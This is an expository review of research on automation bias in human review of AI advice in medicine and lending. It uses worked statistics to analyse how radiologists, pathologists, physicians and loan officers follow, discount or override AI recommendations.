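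Deference can also be rational because checking takes time. If the AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a proper check takes ten minutes and corrects 90% of those errors without adding any, the reviewer spends about 3.7 hours on each error corrected. Skimming may then be reasonable for the reviewer, but an organisation that relies on the review as a safeguard will get much less protection than it expects.

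The argument for always deferring assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. A radiologist who suspects a tumour where the AI system finds none should order the scan if the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If radiologists are right in 32% of such disagreements, they should overrule the AI system even when they know nothing beyond the averages.

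The argument doesn't fully excuse the students in Skitka's experiment either. They knew their gauges were always right, so a glance would have settled any disagreement. At most, they could say looking at the gauges would have taken attention away from steering.

### Dependence is not the same as bias

Statistical dependence concerns how often the reviewer is wrong when the AI system is wrong. A reviewer is biased if they don't make the best use of the advice, given what they know or could easily find out. The table compares four reviewers in the running example. Before seeing the advice, each has an error rate of 10% and makes errors independently of the AI system.

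| What the reviewer does when they disagree | AI errors that pass | Wrongful overrides | Total errors | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Keeps own answer in a random half | 275 | 475 | 750 | 50% |
| Always defers | 500 | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| Stands firm in 80% of cases when right and 10% when wrong | 140 | 95 | 235 | 20% |

The reviewer who always defers to the AI is completely dependent on it, but unbiased if they cannot tell the cases apart. If they could have recognised the same cases as the reviewer in the last row, always deferring is a serious bias that causes 265 additional errors. The reviewer who always keeps their own answer is fully independent but ignores advice that would have helped.

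Even the reviewer in the last row has a degree of dependence of 20%. This reviewer makes the best use of what they can tell, because they keep their own answer only when they see signs that make them right about 79% of the time. They still give up a correct answer in 90 cases. Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting these changes from right to wrong, which they called negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues also use this measure and report a rate of 7% for their pathologists. The count is a useful measure of the harm that advice does, but it can't show by itself that people use advice badly.

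An organisation can estimate how many AI errors will pass from the conditional error rate alone, without knowing the reason for it. But it also needs to know whether reviewers can tell when they are right before it decides whether they should be more willing to disagree. If they can't, encouraging them to disagree will only produce more wrongful overrides.

### Discounting good advice

People can also give advice too little weight. Soll and Larrick (2009), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving 50% would be best when the adviser is independent and as accurate as they are.

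Giving an AI system's advice too little weight does more harm when the advice is more accurate. Suppose that neither the reviewer's nor the AI system's estimates are systematically too high or low, that their errors are independent, and that the reviewer's average squared error is 1. If the AI system is equally accurate, the best weight for its advice is 50%, which reduces the error to 0.50. A weight of 30% reduces it to 0.58, so the reviewer loses little. If the AI system's errors are half as large, its own average squared error is 0.25. The best weight is then 80%, which would reduce the error to 0.20, but a reviewer who gives the advice a weight of only 30% ends up with 0.51, about twice the error of the AI system alone.

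One mistake can make people distrust an aid. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. The loss of trust did no harm in the experiment, because the students could check each diagnosis against the readings. A loan officer who loses trust in a credit model usually can't check its recommendations this way, and may start rejecting good ones.

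Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI estimate. That is sensible if they were more accurate, but confidence alone is no reason to discount advice. Low trust also doesn't reliably prevent people from following wrong advice. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's reliability, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

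## How far does an AI recommendation change clinicians' decisions?

To measure how much a wrong recommendation misleads clinicians, researchers need to know what the same clinicians would have decided without it. The best-known experiment in medicine lacks that comparison. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had simulated the system. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that guides what doctors do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

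| Radiologists' experience | Number | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

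The very experienced radiologists' drop in accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. If they would have got 80% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35. If they would have got 60% right, correct suggestions raised it by about 22 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 15.

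The comparison between the groups has the same problem. All three did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience seems to matter mostly when the suggestion is wrong. Experienced radiologists may be better at resisting wrong advice, or they may just have been right more often even without the suggestions. The very experienced group also had only five people, who each saw 12 wrong suggestions.

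### Experiments in which clinicians answer first

Other researchers record a clinician's first answer, show the AI output, and then let the clinician change the answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this in radiography. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6 points). These losses are much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch and colleagues' results, but the tasks were different, and people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to give it up.

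In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the same sequence with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

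The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to separate the cases CORA got wrong from those it got right:

| | Decisions | Physician wrong before advice | Physician wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |
| CORA right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
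| All | 736 | 215 (29%) | 128 (17%) |

Before they saw any advice, the physicians were wrong in 48% of the cases CORA got wrong, compared with 29% overall, so the cases that were hard for CORA tended to be hard for them too. Seeing CORA's wrong answer then raised their error rate in those cases to 66%. The pattern was similar for endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions, whose error rate in the cases the AI got wrong rose from 48% to 58%.

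The physician was right at first in 48 of the 92 cases and switched to a wrong answer in 17 of those 48. In the other six harmful changes, the physician gave up a right answer that CORA had also given, so some changes of mind evidently have little to do with following bad advice.

### Citations and explanations

Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

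The numbers are small, and the direction of the effect is uncertain. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged the citations more favorably. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the citations to find out whether citations cause the deference. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no group saw CORA's answers without citations. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the question.

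Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was also a good policy on average. In 144 decisions, the physician saw support in CORA's citations and either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of these (84%). The physicians switched to its correct answer 93 times and gave up their own correct answer 15 times. When they saw no support, CORA was still right twice as often as they were (50 cases against 25), but they accepted its correct answer only 34% of the time. Always adopting CORA's answer would have reduced the physicians' errors from 128 to 92, so overall they followed it too little, although they followed it too readily in some of the cases it got wrong.

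Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested systematically biased AI models, which erred in a consistent direction, as a model might if it diagnosed pneumonia too often in older patients. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This may be because a highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. A clinician who finds something in the highlighted area may take it as confirmation.

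Some explanations make people more likely to agree with advice whether or not it is right. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In a third experiment, even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' stated trust in a language model's answers.

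### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

Rosbach and colleagues had participants estimate tumour cell percentages first alone and then with an AI estimate. They also counted how often participants reversed a correct judgement after seeing the AI estimate. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The researchers trained a real AI system on one set of breast cancer images and used it on images from three sets, so it was quite accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

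Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI support, participants changed their answer to the AI's side of this threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct estimate wrong in the other 38, or about 7% of all estimates. They note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

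So the switches towards the AI estimate did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. The average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss that the AI system made decisions about sequencing slightly worse.

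Time pressure did not increase the number of reversals, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), concludes that time pressure made the reversals more severe, because the wrong estimates were further from the truth (27.8 points against 19.4). But the errors varied so widely that chance could easily produce a gap of this size between two groups of 19. The experiment gives better evidence that time pressure moved participants closer to the AI estimate in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

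The analysis of anchoring probably makes the AI's influence look larger than it was. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to predict each final estimate from the participant's own first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). But participants also looked at the image again. If someone ignored the AI and made a fresh estimate, both that estimate and a good AI estimate would tend to be near the true percentage, so the regression would still give the AI some weight.

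The same problem affects a more encouraging result. Participants gave the AI estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists may be able to tell good advice from bad, but a fresh look at the image would also produce some of this difference, because it brings the second estimate closer to whichever earlier number was more accurate. A group that repeated the task without AI support would have shown how much of each effect, and how many of the 38 reversals, to expect from estimating twice.

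### How often wrong advice reverses a right answer

The meaning of a 7% rate depends on how often the AI system was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. They were less accurate with the AI in 32 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of these, or 0.2% of all observations, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is far below 7%, but the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists were misled in 10% of the cases where they could have been.

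The table compares the studies on both measures. The figures for endoscopy come from the data that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

| Field | Advice was wrong in | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | about 27% | 540 | 5% | about 19% |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 17 | 2.3% | 18% |
| Lung pathology | 2.3% | 12 | 0.2% | 10% |
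| Tumour cell percentage | not stated | 38 | 7% | unknown |

Harmful reversals vary about thirtyfold as a share of all decisions, but only about twofold as a share of decisions with wrong advice in the three studies that allow the calculation. These studies are too few and too different to establish a general rate, but they suggest that the overall number of harmful reversals depends at least as much on how often the AI system is wrong as on how readily clinicians follow it.

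The last column doesn't give the conditional error rate, because it leaves out the cases in which the clinician was wrong from the start. The dermatology study had 44 of these cases and 17 reversals. An organisation that counts only reversals will therefore see less than a third of the errors that get past its reviewers.

In the lung pathology trial, clinicians changed 20 right answers to wrong ones for reasons other than adopting a wrong AI answer, which is more than they changed by adopting one. Clinicians who judge the same case twice will change some answers regardless of the advice, so the trial also shows why a comparison group matters.

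### Planted errors in a language model's advice

In a randomised trial that began in June 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with training in AI are still vulnerable to wrong advice. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, but didn't have to. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The graders did not know which group a physician belonged to, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*

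Physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Their 20 hours of training did not protect them completely. The trial can't show whether the training protected them at all, because every participant had taken the course.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, states that the aim is to compare erroneous advice with error-free advice. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the difference between the groups includes the benefit of correct advice as well as any harm from erroneous advice.

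Only about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model. If the flawed suggestions had no effect on those who didn't consult it, the average effect on those who did was about 1.4 times the difference between the groups. The trial was also small. NEJM Clinician reports 44 physicians, while the trial's registration lists 50, and losing six could noticeably change the result if most came from one group.

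Other trials used language models without planting any errors, and found that physicians don't always benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* describes three of them:

- Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4 for diagnosis. They did not do significantly better than colleagues with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.
- In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. They were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.
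- Everett and colleagues (2026) had the AI give either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but the physicians working with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In the first of these trials, physicians can't have followed the model blindly, or they would have done about as well as it did alone. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked the wrong questions or not used the model at all. Trials with planted errors can't reveal this, because they are designed to test what happens when physicians accept too much advice.

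### Do radiologists treat the AI prediction as independent evidence?

To tell whether clinicians follow advice too much or too little, researchers need to know how much clinicians should follow it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) compared professional radiologists' use of AI predictions with this standard. The study varied the information radiologists had about each case, which included AI predictions and contextual information about the patient that the AI system did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

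An invented example shows how a radiologist should combine the two judgements. Half of a group of patients have a disease. The radiologist flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't, so when the radiologist flags a patient, the odds of disease are 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI system has the same error rates. If it also flags the patient, the radiologist should multiply the odds by:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI flags} \mid \text{disease, radiologist flags})}{P(\text{AI flags} \mid \text{no disease, radiologist flags})}$$

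If the two judgements are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But the radiologist and the AI system look at the same image, so what misleads one will often mislead the other. Suppose that among the patients the radiologist flags, the AI system also flags 90% of those with the disease and 60% of those without it. The ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 80% to 86%. A radiologist who assumes independence will count much of the same evidence twice and become too confident.

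Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat the AI prediction as if it were independent of their own information, and also give it too little weight. When the AI system agrees with the radiologist, these two mistakes have opposite effects. In the example, a radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI only 30% of its proper weight would multiply the odds by $4^{0.3}$, or about 1.5, which happens to be the correct factor.

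The mistakes don't cancel when the AI system disagrees with the clinician. If it does not flag the patient, the correct ratio in the example is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the probability of disease should fall from 80% to 50%. Assuming independence gives the same ratio (0.2 / 0.8), so that mistake does no harm here. But a clinician who gives the AI result only 30% of the proper weight lowers the probability only to 73%. Underweighting therefore does its harm in the cases where the advice could have corrected a mistake, which may be part of the reason the AI predictions did not help on average.

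Radiologists can give AI advice too little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases, so this result can be consistent with the experiments in which they followed wrong suggestions. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss valid findings. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI system than to a radiologist with AI support.

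### How experiments differ from daily practice

Clinicians' willingness to follow AI varies a good deal between studies. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that 223 dermatologists judging images in their own field relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct than on incorrect advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which mostly nurses judged short written cases, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. An acceptance rate can include wrong recommendations that participants would have agreed with anyway, so it doesn't measure the AI's influence on their decisions.

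*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' percentages directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Researchers who plant errors decide where they occur, while a real AI system errs most often on difficult cases. If the error is planted in an easy case, nearly every clinician would have been right without the advice and could be misled into a wrong answer, whereas on a difficult case many would have been wrong anyway. Planted errors are therefore good for testing influence, but they remove most of the overlap between the cases that are difficult for the AI system and those that are difficult for clinicians. As a result, the error rate in such a study is not the one that a real AI system and its reviewers would have.

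Errors were also unusually frequent. Almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten mammograms were wrong, far more than any hospital would tolerate. This could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors might make participants suspicious, as an early failure did with the students supervising a simulated life-support system. The experiment would then underestimate how readily clinicians follow a system that is nearly always right. But participants may also be less careful than at work, because their mistakes will not harm patients. Rosbach and colleagues mention this possibility, since their interface left out the clinical background that pathologists normally have.

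### Breast screening with AI support

Breast screening offers evidence from routine care on a much larger scale. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also provided decision support as they read.

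The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could therefore range from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. Screening with AI support found a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%). False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI support and 1.4% without it, according to RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

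These results are good evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole works at least about as well as screening by two radiologists, although most women had only one. If radiologists had become so careless that AI-supported screening missed many more cancers, the trial would have shown it. But the trial can't show whether the radiologists' errors were independent of the AI system's, because very different kinds of review can produce the same overall results.

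Suppose that two hospitals each miss 20 of 100 cancers in screening. In the first, the AI system misses 20 and the radiologists follow it every time, so they catch none of its errors. In the second, the AI system misses 25. The radiologists find 15 of those, or 60%, but they also dismiss 10 cancers that it had correctly marked.

To tell these situations apart, researchers would have to sort the cancers by AI score and count how many of the low-scoring ones the radiologists found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested MASAI's version of the AI system on mammograms that Norwegian radiologists had already read. The system gave the highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. This suggests that under MASAI's rule, about 13% of the cancers found at screening would have gone to a single radiologist, supported by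 an AI system that had not rated them as high risk. The radiologist's independence depends on whether they would still find these cancers, which MASAI's overall results don't show.

### What radiologists did with AI alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each radiologist could choose whether to use software with AI support. At least one did so for 260,739 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests.

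The software tagged mammograms as normal if it found them clearly unsuspicious, and the radiologist could see this tag before reading. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms it found highly suspicious. The radiologist read these without seeing an alert, and one appeared afterward only if they had judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

The safety net records radiologists' judgements both before and after the alert, which most studies of routine care do not. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases (48%). The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a little too strong, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of them.

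The other 873 alerts that radiologists accepted did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Doctors at the site discuss every suspicious mammogram before recalling anyone, and they cleared most of these women (about 536) without further tests. The alerts clearly influenced the radiologists, but the radiologists also rejected more than half of them, and the discussions limited the harm when a radiologist accepted a false alarm.

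Some of the 1,156 AI alerts that radiologists rejected may have been correct. Nobody examined the women flagged by these alerts further at the time, and the published results don't include interval cancers, so the rejections can't all be counted as radiologists resisting a mistaken AI system.

The normal tags are more directly relevant to the errors that matter for a safeguard, which are the cancers the AI system misses. With AI support, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal (1.3 per 10,000). In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software classified as normal without showing them the result (2.3 per 10,000).

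This is only weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less attentive. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.3 to just under 1. Radiologists also chose which software to use for each mammogram, and some read the tagged ones with AI support and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They may also have switched for some tagged mammograms that looked suspicious. And when the tag was visible, they recalled slightly more of the women with tagged mammograms (1.2% against 1.1%), whereas carelessness should have led them to recall fewer.

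Reading times don't settle the question either. Radiologists with AI support typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. They may have relied on the tag, or the tagged mammograms may have been easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure the comparison group's reading times, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They suggest that the tags may even use automation bias to discourage radiologists from recalling healthy women.

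Wrong AI suggestions were also much rarer in routine screening than in the experiments. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms that the AI system classified as normal, or about one in 5,800. A radiologist who read 300 such mammograms a week would find one roughly every 19 weeks. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the AI suggestion was wrong for about one in every three or four mammograms after the first ten. An experiment that short can't reproduce months of correct tags. The PRAIM data come from when the radiologists first started using the software, so their behaviour may have changed since.

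## How far does an AI recommendation change lending and investment decisions?

Lenders see whether applicants repay only if they lend to them, so they rarely find out that they rejected someone who would have repaid. By contrast, a cancer that a radiologist and an AI system both miss often surfaces later, and researchers can then count the mistake.

This hides some of a reviewer's successes and some of their failures. Suppose the credit model's 500 errors in the running example are 200 approvals of people who would default and 300 rejections of people who would repay. A loan officer reviews every case and makes the final decision.

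| The model's error | Cases | Officer lets it stand | Officer corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves someone who would default | 200 | 80 (lender sees the defaults) | 120 (hidden) |
| Rejects someone who would repay | 300 | 195 (hidden) | 105 (lender sees the repayments) |

The officer misses 275 of the 500 errors, so the conditional error rate is 55%. But the lender's records contain only 80 of the missed errors and 105 of the corrections, which would give a rate of 43%. If the records contained a larger share of the missed errors than of the corrections, they would overstate the officer's error rate instead.

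Some researchers avoid the problem by giving reviewers old applications from people who received a loan. They can then see both kinds of error, but only among applicants whom a lender had approved. Researchers who study live decisions have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, or look at something other than approval, such as the interest rate.

### When reviewers see the same information as the model

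In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to make decisions on old applications to the lender Home Credit. They paid the specialists a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. The specialists saw a few key facts about each applicant, such as income, time in the current job and three credit scores. The AI model had all of these facts too.

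After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions. In one, they saw no AI output, and in another, they saw the model's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether this estimate was above or below a threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this *coarsening*.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
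|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right in 66% of cases, compared with 82% for always following the model. The exact score did not help significantly. The message with a threshold of 50 did significantly better than every other condition, although its advantage over the exact score fell from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the applications.

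Less information can lead to better decisions when specialists give the model too little weight. If the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, approval is the better bet, but a specialist who dislikes the file and underweights the score will decline. Telling the specialist only that the score is above 50 groups this applicant with others who scored 80 or 95, so it is a stronger argument for approval than the exact score. The threshold of 50 is right only because the experiment penalizes both kinds of error equally. A lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only applicants who score above 75, and would have to set the threshold there.

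Coarsening the score worked by making the specialists rely more on the model. If they followed the model in a certain share of cases and otherwise decided as they would have alone, the accuracy figures imply a share of 14% with the exact score and 42% with the threshold of 50. This is a rough estimate, because they may have followed the model more readily when it was right.

In this experiment, the specialists did better when they depended more on the model, because their own judgement added no useful information to its score. The experiment is good evidence that coarsening can improve lending decisions, but it does not show that a loan specialist can safeguard against a faulty model.

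Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much with it. Less experienced specialists were less accurate without AI and gained more from it. Specialists who thought they had little insight beyond the model's also responded to it more, whereas those who were confident they had such insight relied on an advantage they did not have. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic effect of showing the AI output before the application instead of after it. But they showed it first in only 10% of cases, roughly 600 decisions, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

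*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 27 bankers at a large German savings bank. Each banker assessed ten personal loans whose outcomes the researchers knew and recommended whether customers should invest in them, once alone and once after seeing an AI model's risk rating. These bankers also had no information advantage, since they and the model used the same seven facts about each loan.

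The bankers' recommendations moved significantly closer to the model's after they saw its ratings, but still differed from the model's in 30% of the 270 final assessments. The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a non-significant difference (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that involving bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. This conclusion is a little too confident, because the figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

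When a banker and the model disagree about whether to invest, exactly one of them is right. Of the 81 disagreements, the bankers must have been right in about 37 and the model in about 44. So the bankers did not follow the model blindly, but when they overrode it, they were right slightly less than half the time.

The researchers then gave advice to 130 of the bank's customers, who decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. For four of the loans, the AI alone and the bankers working with it had given the same advice. Customers followed this advice 79% of the time if they believed a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time if they believed it came from the AI alone. A follow-up experiment suggests that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust rather than belief in the advice's accuracy.

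A human reviewer can therefore make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate. Customers in this experiment benefited because the advice was usually good. But when the model and the banker both recommend a bad investment, only the customer can still reject it, and the banker's involvement probably makes the customer less likely to do so.

When an AI system recommends a number, people's own first estimates can keep them from accepting it. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues had 257 business students in South Korea rate the credit of 30 companies on a 20-point scale. The students made a first estimate, saw the AI system's rating, and could then accept the advice and change their estimate. They accepted it in 2,520 of 7,710 cases (33%).

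Students were more likely to accept advice that was far from their own estimate. Each additional point of difference raised the acceptance rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points. But when they accepted distant advice, they moved a slightly smaller share of the way towards it. This is also anchoring, but on the student's own estimate instead of the AI system's. This anchoring effect was small in both versions of the experiment, but stronger when students had also seen the company's rating from the previous year.

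Students who moved further towards the AI rating were more accurate, but Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by closeness to the ratings in a commercial database, which they had also used to train the AI system. They did not test whether the ratings predicted which companies would default. For about half of the students, the AI system based its advice partly on their first estimates, so agreement between student and system was weaker evidence that the rating was right.

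### When officers know something the model does not

Models tend to outperform human lenders when everything relevant is in the loan file. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, describe two studies in which a model did better than human lenders, one on small-business loans and one on car loans. In the first, by Liu, loan officers used fewer of the available facts than the model and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. Officers might still contribute information that is not in the file, which Chen and colleagues tested at a Chinese small-business lender.

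From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model made all the company's lending decisions. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. So the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour.

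The loan officers often went against the model's recommendations. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the roughly 18,500 approved loans in the study. Officers also lent more than it recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), charged lower rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms. The officers' terms earned more on 52% of loans, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent. This is largely because the officers lent more than the model recommended. A bigger loan earns more if the borrower repays and loses more if they default, and a few very large losses pulled the officers' average down.

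These results don't show whether the officers were right to overrule the model's rejections. To estimate the profit on the model's terms, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent to the same borrower even if the model had advised against it. For most of the loans, they therefore compared two sets of terms for a borrower whom the model would have rejected. In a second calculation, they replaced the model's rate on these loans with the average rate on the company's other loans, and their conclusions stayed the same. Neither calculation includes applicants whom the officers rejected. The 61% figure also leaves them out, whether the model had advised rejecting or approving them, so it is not the officers' override rate.

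The differences between loans are more informative. Officers did better relative to the model when their written comments were longer or mentioned details such as the borrower's suppliers, the reasons for a lawsuit, or support from family, such as one borrower's son who was willing to help pay the interest. Each of these was associated with an additional profit of between 0.2% and 0.9% of the amount lent, and the association was stronger for loans that the model had recommended rejecting. This supports the idea that the officers' private information has value, although officers may also write more about borrowers they already have good reason to trust.

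A randomised experiment supports the same conclusion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied firms that extend trade credit, which means letting business customers pay later. All of the firms used credit scores from the same platform, but a randomly chosen half could adjust the scores with a slider. According to Chen and colleagues, this added discretion reduced credit risk further, especially for private clients without social media accounts. The model presumably has less information about such clients, so a lender who knows them can add more.

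The evidence from LendingClub, an American lending platform, is harder to interpret. An algorithm set borrowers' interest rates, and staff then verified some borrowers, including a group the platform picked at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the human adjustments helped predict defaults even after accounting for the algorithm's rates.

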